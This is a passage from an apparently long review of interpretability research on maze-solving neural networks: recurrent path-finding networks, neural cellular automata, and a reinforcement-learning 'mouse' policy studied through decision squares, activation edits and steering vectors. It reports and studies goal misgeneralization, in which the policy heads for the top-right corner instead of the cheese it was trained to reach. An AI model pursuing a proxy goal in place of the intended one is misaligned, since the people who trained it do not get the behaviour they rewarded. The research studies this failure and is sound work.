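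Training with a percolation of 0.01 greatly raised accuracy across the whole range of test mazes, especially for DT-Net. By the formula above, even this low setting puts at least one loop in about 15% of the 9×9 training mazes. In those mazes, a network that leaves every loop in place is always wrong and is penalised in training.

As the training percolation increased, the networks became more accurate overall but worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. DT-Net trained on mazes without loops still solved the large perfect mazes without error. The networks trained on mazes with loops did best near their training conditions and got worse as either size or percolation moved away from them. Knutson and colleagues could not match these networks' answers to any known algorithm.

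One possible reason is that the task had become harder to extend to larger mazes. A network that fills dead ends only has to track whether each cell is still open, which works the same way in a maze of any size. But to choose the shorter way around a loop, a network must compare lengths. On a grid of 5×5 cells those lengths are always small, so a network could learn a way of comparing them that fails for longer paths. If so, training on a few larger mazes with long loops should help more than adding more loops to small ones.

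The choice of network made less difference than the choice of mazes. With one exception, DT-Net and IT-Net generalised about equally well after the same training, though they differ in design and in how they learn. Even when trained only on loop-free mazes, IT-Net solved mazes with loops better than the other networks did after the same training. In one example it found a different shortest path from the one in the answer key, and in another it returned a valid path of length 11 where the shortest was 8, so it evidently did not just leave the loops in place. Two networks that learn from the same loop-free mazes and agree on nearly all of them can therefore still handle loops differently.

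### Fixed points and cycles

Bansal and colleagues had explained DT-Net's stability by saying that its activations converge to a fixed point, where they stop changing. This seemed to fit the idea of an algorithm that finishes. Their evidence was that the activations changed less and less with each iteration, but the change did not have to reach zero. Anil and colleagues had already found that one of their networks settled into a repeating cycle instead, and into a different cycle when they ran it with another numerical method, yet it solved over 99.9% of the mazes either way.

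To find out how common such cycles are, Knutson and colleagues ran each network for 3,000 iterations and then recorded its activations over the next 400. They treated these activations as a cloud of points and counted the separate clumps and the holes in it. A single clump without a hole means that the network has settled at a fixed point. Two clumps mean that it alternates between two states, or between two loops if each clump is a ring around a hole.

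PI-Net and IT-Net reached a fixed point on every maze. DT-Net did so on 15 of 100 mazes at 9×9 and on none at the five larger sizes, from 19×19 to 59×59. At those sizes it alternated between two points on 88% to 100% of mazes, and on most of the rest it went through more complicated cycles.

None of this had any visible connection with accuracy. DT-Net's activations almost never settled on the larger mazes, but it solved all of them. PI-Net's activations settled on every 69×69 maze, but it still got some wrong. The reason is that the network's last layers turn many different activations into the same picture, so the activations can keep changing while the marked path stays the same. A rule that stops a network once its activations have nearly stopped changing will therefore usually fail to stop DT-Net, and has to use the output instead.

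Whether a network reaches a fixed point or keeps cycling is therefore poor evidence of whether it has learned a correct method. This result is less of a problem for path independence, because a network that cycles can still end up behaving the same way from every starting state, which is all that path independence requires.

### A narrower algorithm, or none

DT-Net's failures on mazes with loops do not show that it failed to learn an algorithm, because an algorithm may work only on certain inputs. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, can give wrong answers if some connections have negative lengths. Dead-end filling similarly requires a maze without loops. None of the training mazes had loops, so training did not favor a method that could handle them.

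Knutson and colleagues suggest that this may be a case of goal misgeneralization, like the mouse that ran to the corner instead of the cheese, and ask whether such networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data. The parallel is loose. It makes sense to say the mouse had a different goal because it reached the corner competently, but DT-Net's outputs on a maze with loops are consistent with either success at removing dead ends or a failed attempt to find a path.

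Saying that a network learned a narrower algorithm can also excuse any failure, because one could shrink the set of mazes the algorithm was supposed to cover until only the solved ones remained. For mazes with loops, the claim about filling avoids this problem because it predicts which squares the network will mark wrongly. A lookup table or a collection of local habits would not be expected to make exactly those mistakes in thousands of new mazes.

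DT-Net's failures on mazes with several exits at the start, however, count directly against the claim that it learned dead-end filling, because dead-end filling works on those mazes. "Dead-end filling, but only from a dead end" describes the results but doesn't explain why the network still solves some of these mazes. The two-paint procedure would be a real, narrower algorithm if it predicted the errors. Until someone identifies a procedure that does, the safest description is that DT-Net does path search on mazes like those in its training, at any size tested, by a method that usually gives the same answers as dead-end filling.

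The order of the experiments also matters. Changing the maze size works well for ruling out local heuristics but poorly for distinguishing one search method from another, which adding loops can do. Changing the start position should make no difference to any of the textbook methods, so it is the best of the three tests for detecting something that nobody had thought to include among the possible explanations.

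### Neural cellular automata in 2026

In two studies from autumn 2026, researchers trained neural cellular automata, grids of identical cells that normally take input only from their neighbours, to solve mazes. Etcheverry and colleagues trained their network for about three minutes on 9×9 mazes, and it solved every test maze up to 201×201. On the 1,000 test mazes of that largest size, it needed about a forty-fourth of the arithmetic that DT-Net's design needed for 2,000 iterations. The gap in accuracy, 100% against 74% for DT-Net, makes DT-Net look worse than it was, because most of its failures were due to one pixel.

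The training resembles progressive loss. It saves unfinished states and later resumes from them, so the network learns to continue from many different stages. Etcheverry and colleagues also added noise, erased circular patches of activations and sometimes replaced the maze with another while the network was working on it. The network generalised less well without these measures. Because it was trained with erased activations and swapped mazes, its recovery from them is less informative than that of DT-Net, which had no such training.

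Its outputs show activity spreading along all the corridors in parallel, then retreating from the dead ends until only the path is left. In one experiment on 201×201 mazes, squares with already confident outputs updated less often. After Etcheverry and colleagues erased some patches, most of the activity was in the damaged areas and at the edge of the retreating front, while finished parts of the path stayed largely inactive. They describe the method as a seemingly exact path-finding algorithm, with an expanding wave followed by backtracking. The backtracking looks much like dead-end filling.

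The pictures support that description, but it has not been checked with the tests on which DT-Net did poorly. The size test uses the same family of mazes as before, with one solution each and the start in a dead end. A network could score perfectly on these mazes at 201×201 and still fail completely once a maze contains a loop. Etcheverry and colleagues trained a larger version on Maze-Hard, where loops are common, and it did well. The design can therefore handle loops, but this result doesn't show whether the network trained on small perfect mazes can.

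Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, also trained a network on the 30×30 mazes of Maze-Hard. The network learns where on the grid each square should get information from, and these places can change with the maze and from step to step. Averaged over five training runs, it found a valid path in 98.6% of the test mazes and a shortest path in 94.2%. The same design with ordinary 3×3 patches found a valid path in only 2.5%.

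Spitznagel and Keuper conclude that purely local perception is not enough for these mazes. Etcheverry and colleagues' results contradict this, since their network also used 3×3 patches and reproduced the labelled path in most of the same test mazes. The length of the training runs may explain the difference. Spitznagel and Keuper ran their networks for 18 to 24 steps at a time. Information can cross at most 24 squares in that time, but the paths are at least 110 squares long. Some runs resumed from saved states, but each weight update still took account of only those few steps. Etcheverry and colleagues ran their network for 256 steps and updated the weights over stretches of 128. Spitznagel and Keuper's 3×3 version therefore seems to have failed because of how it was trained, not because its perception was local.

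Spitznagel and Keuper also tested a trained network on mazes from a different generator, which none of the earlier studies had done. They produced 1,000 mazes of the same size with a version of Prim's algorithm, which grows a maze by repeatedly attaching a random neighbouring cell. These mazes differ from the training mazes in their corridors and density of walls. Without further training, the network found a valid path in all of them and a shortest path in 99.4%.

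This shows that the network did not depend on peculiarities of the Maze-Hard generator. But it scored higher on the unfamiliar mazes than on the familiar ones, which suggests that the unfamiliar ones were easier. Prim's algorithm tends to produce many short dead ends, so a solver can reject most wrong turns by looking only a short way ahead. It also normally produces perfect mazes, in which every valid path is the shortest. The 0.6-point gap between the scores for valid and shortest paths means either that some of these mazes had loops or that the check for a valid path tolerated a few extra marked squares. If the mazes were perfect, dead-end filling would have solved all 1,000, so the test cannot show whether the network finds shortest paths or just removes dead ends.

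## Watching what a maze policy does where two goals diverge

A recurrent maze network marks a whole route, which a tester can compare square by square with the route an algorithm finds. The cheese-seeking mouse outputs only one move at a time, and most of its moves would suit several goals equally well. Mini and colleagues therefore studied it at the one square in each maze where going to the cheese and going to the top-right corner require different moves.

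### The policy and its training

The mouse in the introduction, which ignored the cheese and ran to the corner, followed one of 15 policies that Langosco and colleagues trained. When policy n was trained, the cheese was on a random open square among the n × n squares at the top right. In the tests, it could be anywhere in the maze. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the policy with n = 5, the 15-layer network described earlier. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode, and by the end of training the mouse got the cheese nearly every time.

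Each maze has exactly one path between any two open squares and measures up to 25×25 squares, including walls. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The network controlling it receives an image of the whole maze at every step but has no memory, so each choice depends only on the current image.

With n = 5, the cheese is often away from the corner even in training, so running to the corner does not always reach it. The mouse must therefore have learned something about the cheese itself, yet in some test mazes it went to the corner instead of the cheese. Langosco and colleagues found that policies trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

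### Decision squares

A step along a corridor doesn't show where the mouse is heading, since there is only one way forward. Many forks don't show it either, because the routes to the cheese and to the corner often leave by the same exit. A perfect maze has no loops, so there is only one route to each, and the two routes cannot meet again once they part. They therefore part at one square at most, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square.

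Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and ran the policy once in each. They discarded mazes without a decision square, because the mouse has no choice to make in them. They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 region, partly to study behaviour outside the training conditions and partly because cheese there is probably only a few steps from the decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs.

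They scored whether the mouse reached the cheese, not which way it turned at the decision square. These can differ because the network only assigns probabilities to the moves, and the game then picks one at random. Suppose a mouse heading for the cheese had a 1% chance at each step of going permanently off course. It would reach cheese 10 steps away 90% of the time, but cheese 50 steps away only 61% of the time. Distance would then seem to make the mouse less likely to choose the cheese, even if it had no influence on the choice.

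The mouse may also find the cheese by accident. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that in a related task, with 5×5 mazes and no dead ends, even an agent that moved at random usually reached a goal object before time ran out. Langosco and colleagues controlled for such accidents in another game, where the goal was a coin, by calculating how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it anyway. The same control would work for the cheese mazes if one hid the cheese from the network and counted how often the mouse crossed its square. A mouse that was only heading for the corner would probably reach cheese near the corner more often than cheese far from it, which matters for the results below.

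### Predicting the outcome from distances

Mini and colleagues asked which distances predict whether the mouse gets the cheese. They considered eleven features. Ten were the straight-line distance and the path distance (the number of steps through the maze) from the cheese to the decision square, and from each of these to the corner square and to the 5×5 region. The eleventh was the cheese's straight-line distance from the bottom-left of the grid.

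They used logistic regression, which fits an equation of the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the probability that the mouse reaches the cheese, the x's are the distances and the b's are coefficients. A negative coefficient means that the mouse gets the cheese less often as that distance grows. Their version also penalises large coefficients, which tends to set those of unhelpful features to exactly zero. They fitted each equation to 80% of the runs and tested it on the other 20%.

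Six of the eleven features did better on their own than always predicting "reaches the cheese". All six were distances from the cheese, and all had negative coefficients. Mini and colleagues kept three of them for the main analysis:

| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to corner square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Path from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
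| Straight line from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

With all three distances, accuracy was 82.4%. The baseline is 71.4% rather than 50%, because always predicting "reaches the cheese" is right that often. Predictions from the three distances had about 38% fewer errors than that baseline.

Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, since the same mouse may act differently on different runs of the same maze. Running each maze many times would show how much better a prediction could get. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 100 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then gave them mazes containing two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They ran 100 episodes for every pair of objects, which reduced the noise from variation between runs. A single preference score per object predicted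 which object an agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting. This is easier than predicting the outcome of one run, so their agents weren't necessarily more predictable than the mouse.

### How well the straight-line effect holds up

The surprising feature in the table is the last one. Once the equation includes the number of steps to the cheese, the straight-line distance should add nothing if the mouse cares only about how far it has to walk. The two distances are strongly correlated, however, at 0.886, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. For two features with correlation r, the variance of each coefficient grows by a factor of

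1 / (1 − r²) = 1 / (1 − 0.886²) ≈ 4.65

compared with uncorrelated features. Values above 4 are a common warning sign. The coefficients are therefore about twice as uncertain as they would otherwise be, and even their signs could be misleading.

To check the signs, Mini and colleagues fitted all six successful features together on 2,000 random splits of the data. The three features in the table kept their signs throughout. Others did not, such as the path distance from the cheese to the corner, which had a negative coefficient on its own but a positive one, +1.142, in the joint equation. (The paper prints the straight-line coefficient from this test as +0.523. An earlier write-up has −0.523, which must be the correct sign if it never flipped.)

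The 2,000 splits show that the sign doesn't depend on a handful of mazes, but any two of the training sets share at least three-quarters of their runs, so the splits can't show that it would reappear in new data. A second set of 10,000 mazes was a better test. Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, describe the same analysis in more detail and report that dropping the straight-line distance to the cheese didn't reduce accuracy on the second set. On the first set it had reduced accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, or about seven mazes in a test set of just over 1,000. Grietzer and Turner are confident about the other two features but call the evidence for this one weak.

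Turner had proposed testing for the effect before the project began, which counts in its favour, because it was not simply picked out afterwards as the most interesting of eleven results. He expected it because of shard theory, the idea that training by reward produces a collection of heuristics, each active in situations like those where it was rewarded.

Mini and colleagues also fitted the three features to 13 of the policies, with n from 3 to 15. The coefficients for the path distance to the cheese and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for the straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine policies, zero in three and positive in the policy with n = 14. Two of the nine negative coefficients were very close to zero.

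Each policy had only about 550 mazes, so a weak effect could easily be missed. The penalty on large coefficients also tends to drop one of two strongly correlated features. If the ten non-zero signs were independent coin flips, nine or more would be negative only about 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a flaw in the equation could produce the same sign across policies.

### A heuristic, an artefact or an odd preference

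Suppose the effect is real. As *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* points out, an optimal policy for this task follows a shortest path to the cheese, so it would never choose the corner over the cheese. To explain the mouse as a planner, one has to give it a second goal. The simplest such planner attaches a fixed value V to each goal and discounts it by a factor γ for every step of the journey. It goes for the cheese when

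V(cheese) · γ^d(cheese) > V(corner) · γ^d(corner)

where each d is a path distance from the decision square. Straight-line distance appears nowhere in this condition, so if it affects the choice when both path distances are fixed, the mouse is not this planner.

Even the effect of path distance fits this planner poorly. Langosco and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999, so 50 extra steps reduce the value of a goal by only about 5%. Path distance would rarely change the choice unless the mouse valued the two goals almost equally or discounted future reward much more steeply than in training.

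The effect would follow directly from a perceptual heuristic in which the cheese attracts the mouse more when it looks close in the picture, whatever walls lie between them. *Exploring Shard-like Behavior* (2024) describes a test of the same policy in mazes without walls. Adding cheese changed the mouse's moves near the cheese but hardly affected them far away. Probes could still detect the cheese almost perfectly in most layers, wherever the mouse was, so the information was present in the network even where it made little difference to behaviour.

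But removing the walls also removes most of the difference between path distance and straight-line distance. Cheese three squares to the right and four up is seven steps away and five squares away in a straight line, and the two distances usually increase together. The experiment therefore shows that the cheese's influence is local, but not which of the two distances it depends on.

The cheese's distance from the mouse also can't fully explain the mouse's choices. In one of Mini and colleagues' examples, the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese near the corner. In another maze, it doesn't make even a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner. Grietzer and Turner suggest that the cheese's distances from the mouse and the corner both matter because, in training, the mouse turned off toward the cheese almost only when the cheese was close to both.

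The effect could also be an artefact of the equation, which assumes that each extra step to the cheese changes the log-odds by the same amount. If the first few steps matter more than later ones, the equation fits the effect of path distance badly, and a correlated feature such as straight-line distance can compensate for part of the error. This would happen in every policy and every split of the data, so consistent signs cannot rule it out.

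Grietzer and Turner edited mazes by hand to change path distance and straight-line distance separately. When they lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn toward the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move at the decision square, so mice going astray later did not affect the result. The opposite edit, changing the straight-line distance but not the path distance, is harder to make, and their results with it were mixed.

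Matched mazes could also separate the effect of path distance from that of straight-line distance. Cheese 14 steps away along the path can be 14 squares away in a straight line, at the end of a corridor, or only two squares away, behind a wall. A tester could collect many such pairs of mazes, with the cheese equally far from the corner in both, and compare how likely the policy is to turn toward the cheese. Because path distance is the same within each pair, this test needs no assumption about how that probability varies with path distance.

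A planner with a distorted preference is the hardest alternative to exclude. The mouse might compute both routes perfectly but value cheese more when it looks close. Grietzer and Turner proposed a planner that might explain the two firmer effects. It gains value on every turn from being near the corner, gains a fixed amount for reaching the cheese, discounts the future and doesn't know that the cheese ends the episode. They doubted it would predict the details well but had not tested it. If the value of the cheese can depend on any feature of the maze, some planner will fit almost any set of choices at decision squares.

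The mouse's moves after the decision square would be more informative. Every step toward the cheese shortens the path to it and lengthens the path back to the corner. A discounting planner with a fixed value for each goal in this maze therefore has no reason to turn back. A mouse drawn by straight-line distance might turn back where the corridor bends away from the cheese. One could test this by placing the mouse at each square along the route and reading off its move probabilities.

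A lasting attraction to the corner would not be strange in itself. *Localizing Goal Misgeneralization in a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) speculates that the mouse learned to run to the corner early in training and never fully lost the habit. Similarly, Brown and Young found that agents they trained on one goal and then another kept some of their preference for the first goal's features.

### Choosing a target and finding the way to it

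These statistics don't show how the mouse finds its way once it has a target, because a mouse that searches could have the same preference between cheese and corner as one that follows local cues. Langosco and colleagues likewise state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, in which a trained network itself carries out an optimization process, such as a search.

The mouse has no memory, which is evidence against simple guessing at forks. If it returned to a fork from a dead end, it would see the same picture as before and choose among the exits with the same probabilities, so it couldn't rule out the branch it had just tried. To get the cheese in nearly every training maze, it probably has to pick the right exit most of the time. But it might do this by favouring exits that point up and to the right and avoiding dead ends that are visibly short. A useful baseline would be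 that rule's score at every fork on the way to the corner, including the forks before the decision square, which the regression leaves out.

The *Localizing* study provides some evidence that the walls affect the choice of direction. It compares two mazes that differ by one wall, which determines whether the mouse must go up or right to reach the cheese. Each maze was shown in four rotations. The activations of one channel in the last convolutional layer added up to more than 35 in the two pictures where the route led up, and to no more than 10.4 in the other six.

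A similar channel correlates with moves to the right. In mazes with the cheese outside the training region, when this channel was strongly active at a decision square, the mouse went right 98% of the time. Going right led toward the corner in 67% of these mazes and toward the cheese in the other 33%. By this layer, the network seems to have combined the choice of target with a direction, but these results don't show how it computed the direction.

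Changing one wall is also not enough to show that the network searches for a path, since a rule that checks only nearby openings would respond to a wall close to the mouse. A stronger test would close an opening far beyond the fork and make another elsewhere, so that the maze stays perfect but a different exit becomes correct. Repeating this at increasing distances would show how far ahead a wall can be and still affect the network's choice.

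Turner doubts that a network like this could learn an explicit search algorithm such as Dijkstra's, because search is awkward to express in deep convolutional networks. The recurrent networks in the previous section are also convolutional and do search for paths, but they can repeat their layers thousands of times, whereas the mouse's network makes one pass through 15 layers for each move.

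## Editing the goal inside a maze policy and checking the edit

The mouse's choices at decision squares show which target it prefers, but not what in the network sets that target. Mini and colleagues could often redirect the mouse by editing activations that seemed to hold the cheese's position. Their controls are fairly good evidence that these activations influence where the mouse goes, but much weaker evidence about how it finds its way there.

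### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The edits target a layer about halfway through the network. It outputs 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers laid over the picture of the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. In channel 55, the numbers are positive around the cheese and mostly negative elsewhere, and when the cheese moves, the positive patch moves with it. Mini and colleagues visually inspected all 128 channels and found 11 that follow the cheese in this way.

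Such channels can appear even in a network that never acts on them. A convolutional layer applies the same filter everywhere, so a filter that responds to the colour of the cheese produces a patch of activation that moves with the cheese. Picking channels by eye also favours those with a clear visual pattern, so a channel that encoded the cheese's position less visibly would have been left among the other 117.

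### Resampling and its controls

Mini and colleagues used the resampling test described earlier to check whether these channels matter only because they hold the cheese's position. In 200 mazes, replacing the channels' values with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

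The gap is good evidence that the channels pass on the cheese's position, but it is hard to tell how much of the network's information about the cheese they carry. The mouse sometimes ignores cheese, and the new location may lie on the same side of the fork as the old one, so even a perfect edit would leave many moves unchanged. Measuring how often the most likely move changes when someone moves the real cheese would provide the missing comparison. If it changed 45% of the time, the 11 channels would account for nearly all of the effect, but if it changed 80% of the time, they would account for about half.

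The 40% also includes any change of move, even one that doesn't lead toward the new location. In Mini and colleagues' examples, the mouse headed for the new location when that location was near the top-right corner. When the new location was at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner instead, much as it often ignores real cheese far from that corner.

As a second control, Mini and colleagues tested whether any 11 channels would have given a similar result. For each of 30 mazes, they computed the probabilities of the mouse's moves at every open square, resampled the original 11 channels and measured the average change in those probabilities. They then did the same with 11 channels chosen at random from the rest.

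| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

When the cheese in the other maze was in a random place, the change was 0.38 percentage points larger for the cheese-tracking channels and 0.06 points smaller for the random channels. So the position of that cheese mattered only for the channels that seemed to track it, as the hypothesis predicts.

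The 0.88% is harder to explain. Resampling the cheese-tracking channels with the cheese in the same place should have had almost no effect, but it had a larger effect than resampling the random channels in either condition. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate, and suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually strong influence on the mouse's moves. That is plausible, but it doesn't make the result consistent with the strict version of the hypothesis, because a channel that held only the cheese's position would have no effect in the same-place condition, however influential it was. These channels probably also carry some information about the walls, perhaps because their filters cover the area around the cheese.

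The effects could be important even though the percentages are small, because most squares are in corridors, where the cheese's position often makes no difference. The largest mazes have 337 open squares, so completely reversing the mouse's choice at one of them changes the average by only 0.3 percentage points. This may be why the same-place effect is 70% as large as the random-place effect when averaged over all squares, but only about a quarter as large at decision squares. The decision-square test is more relevant, and it would be worth repeating with random channels, preferably ones with as much general influence as the chosen 11.

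Both tests would be cleaner if the replacement values came from the same maze with only the cheese moved. The walls would then match, so any change in the mouse's moves would have to come from the cheese's new position.

### Moving the target by hand

Resampling replaces whole channels, but Mini and colleagues also tried changing a single activation. They set one of the 256 numbers in channel 55, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5 and made no other edits. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to the edited activation, though this didn't work for every location.

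Damage to the network could not easily explain this, because making the same edit in different positions sends the mouse to different places. The rest of the channel seems to matter little. Replacing all its other values with −0.2, which erases the patch at the real cheese, steered the mouse about as well and made the real cheese slightly less attractive.

To measure the effect over whole mazes, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, targeted every open square in turn, and computed what they call the normalised path probability:

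P = (π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁))^(1/t)

Here t is the number of steps on the path from the start to the target, and π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the mouse makes the correct move at the i-th square along it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the mouse follows the whole path without a wrong move, and taking the t-th root makes short and long paths comparable. If every correct move has a probability of 0.9, the score is 0.9 for a path of any length.

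The mouse passes many squares on its way to the corner even without an edit, so Mini and colleagues compared scores under four conditions on 100 mazes: the unedited policy, the edit to channel 55, an edit of +1.0 to all 11 channels, and real cheese placed on the target square. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for editing channel 55 and 0.695 for editing all 11. Both edits scored higher than the unedited policy but lower than real cheese.

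Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. The edit may also work less well than real cheese because it sets a single point in each of the 11 channels, whereas real cheese produces a natural pattern in them. Resampling would separate these explanations by giving the 11 channels their real values from a maze with cheese on the target square. If the mouse still did worse than with real cheese, the remaining difference would have to come from other channels.

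A more serious weakness, similar to the problem with step accuracy, is that the score can be too high. Suppose a path has 20 steps, and the mouse moves correctly 99% of the time at 19 of them but only 1% of the time at the fork where it has to leave its usual route. It would walk straight to the target in fewer than one attempt in 100, yet score 0.79, higher than either average above. The score can also be too low. A mouse that stands still half the time and otherwise always steps correctly is sure to arrive, but scores 0.5. Counting how often the edited mouse reaches its target within a time limit would avoid both problems.

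### Targets far from the usual route

The policy is much harder to steer to targets far from its route to the top-right corner. With edits to the seven channels that Mini and colleagues call effective, the score fell from about 0.9 for targets on that route to under 0.3 for targets 25 steps from it. The unedited policy also scores lower far from the route, so they plotted the ratio of the edited policy's score to the unedited policy's. On average, the ratio stayed above 1 at every distance, so the edit helped even where scores remained low. Only large mazes have squares very far from the route, so part of the decline may be due to maze size.

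The average score was also lower in larger mazes. But Turner, who supervised the project, had got the impression from individual mazes that the mouse was harder to redirect in small ones. Both could be true, because every square in a small maze is close to the usual route, so the score is high even if the edit does nothing.

The decline is evidence against a general route-finder that accepts any target, because one might expect such a route-finder to reach all squares about equally well. The decline has two possible causes. The mouse's preference for the corner may override the edited target, or the mouse may head for the target and then fail to find its way. In the first case the mouse would stay on its usual route at the fork, and in the second it would leave the route correctly and go wrong later. The separate step probabilities would show which happened, but averaging them over the whole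 path hides the difference.

### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that an experimenter adds to, or subtracts from, a layer's activations every time the network runs. Mini and colleagues computed their "cheese vector" from two pictures of the same maze, with the mouse at the start in both:

cheese vector = activations with cheese − activations without cheese

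At the start square, subtracting this vector gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so the result there is guaranteed. The experiment is informative because they also subtracted the same vector at every later position. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the effect was not just the result of disturbing the layer.

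The vector seems to work mainly by hiding the cheese from the network. In some mazes, the mouse behaved just as it did when there was no cheese, but in at least one it did not. The vector also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. If the vector made the mouse lose interest in cheese generally, the cheese's position should not matter.

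Turner then tested the method on the other policies that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He had deliberately avoided looking at these policies and had recorded beforehand an 80% chance that the method would clearly work on at least seven of the 14. It worked on every policy that ever went out of its way for cheese, though the result was ambiguous for the one trained with cheese in the top-right 2×2 squares. The cheese vector is therefore one of the better-replicated results about these networks.

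The second vector, the "top-right vector", is the activations for a copy of a maze with a corridor opened to the extreme top-right corner, minus the activations for the original maze. (The formula printed in the paper reverses this order, but the paper's caption for the two mazes and Turner's write-up both match the order given here.) Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, including in some mazes where it normally stops short. In January 2023, Turner had tried and failed to find vectors for anything other than cheese, so the two vectors that worked are not a random sample of what he tried.

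The top-right vector often transferred between mazes, but one taken from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. The mouse still behaved roughly sensibly in one maze when the vector was multiplied by 10, but multiplying it by 20 ruined the mouse's choices. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once.

Each vector works in only one direction. Adding the cheese vector doesn't make the mouse seek cheese more, and subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make it avoid the corner. Turner had no explanation for this. It would make sense if the vectors change what the network detects in the picture. Subtracting the cheese vector would then stop the network from detecting the cheese, and adding the top-right vector would make it detect a corridor that isn't in the picture. The opposite edits would have no effect because the network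 already detects the cheese and doesn't detect a corridor.

Mini and colleagues prefer to think of the top-right vector as raising the priority of going to the corner. One could test this by adding the vector in mazes that already have the corridor. If it only indicates an opening, it should have little effect there, but if it raises a priority, it should draw the mouse to the corner more strongly. The detection account also has an exception. In the policy trained with cheese in the top-right 6×6 squares, adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in the one maze that Turner describes.

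### A motivation or a belief

The researchers described channel 55 as part of the mouse's "cheese-seeking motivation". The reader mentioned earlier thought the channel was at least as likely to be a belief about where the cheese is.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "wants". Turner takes "wants X" to mean only that something influences the policy to steer toward X in certain contexts. On this definition, anything that influences where the network goes is part of its motivation, including a record of where the cheese is. More substantively, the team found that editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze, whereas editing channel 55 worked more widely. They therefore suggested that each channel starts a slightly different computation, which draws the mouse to cheese under different conditions.

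The reader accepted that motivations must consist of simple parts and that changing a belief can redirect behaviour, but objected that this would not give reliable control over a more capable agent. To keep a thief out of a house, someone could lie about where the jewels are, but the thief would still want them and might use the false information in an unforeseen way. The team replied that controlling advanced AI by such edits was not its main aim.

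The evidence favours the reader's description of channel 55. The channel follows the cheese and affects behaviour mostly through the cheese's position, and the cheese vector acts much like hiding the cheese. But this network is poorly suited to settling the question because cheese was always worth reaching in training, so the network never needed to represent where the cheese is separately from whether to go there. An agent that sometimes has to pass one object to reach another would be a better test.

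### Editing the direction instead of the target

The follow-up study that found channels for "up" and "right" in the last convolutional layer, described in the previous section, also included an edit. Its author set the "up" channel to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% before the edit. (In the largest mazes it so rarely reached cheese in that corner that the comparison would have shown little.)

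This supports the view that the channel pushes the mouse upward, often wrongly when the cheese is outside the region used in training. But the mazes were chosen because the mouse rarely needs to go up in them, so almost any edit that weakened its upward moves might have helped. Setting equally active random channels to zero would make the result more convincing, as would repeating the edit with the cheese at the top left, where losing the "up" signal should make the mouse do worse.

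According to the follow-up, the misgeneralisation might be localised to such channels. The wrong choice at least becomes visible there as a direction, though the choice itself may happen earlier. The signal is also spread widely. When the author set 16 of the most important channels to zero in one maze, many of the mouse's move probabilities changed, but it would still have gone to the cheese. Zero was an abnormal value for some of those channels, one of which normally ranges from about 20 to 55.

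### A policy with several goals

A master's student at the University of Cape Town later studied a maze policy that has to choose among several objects. In the game Heist, the agent collects a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. The network was similar to the mouse's but smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of 15.

The student put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the activations as the agent approached. No channel in the layers examined seemed specific to one object. The same channels were active for all four, though at different levels. Their average activations rose and fell together, with correlations of 0.956 and 0.931 in two of the layers. Similarly, single features in sparse autoencoders trained on these layers could redirect the agent toward several different objects.

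The number of goals may not explain why the policy with one goal has dedicated channels and the policy with several goals has shared ones, because the two networks also differ in depth and training.

If the level of activation indicates the target, shifting every activation by the same amount might change which object the agent goes for. The student tested this in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, varying which arm held which object so that a preference for one direction could not explain the result. The unedited agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first 52% of the time.

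If the edit merely confused the agent, it might pick an arm at random, which would give each object about 25%. The results for the green and red keys are well above that. But in the second layer, the best offset for the gem raised its share only to 12%, which is not evidence of steering toward it. The student tried a range of offsets and reported the best, and nobody could have predicted which would work. The red key needed a negative offset in the fourth layer but a positive one in the second.

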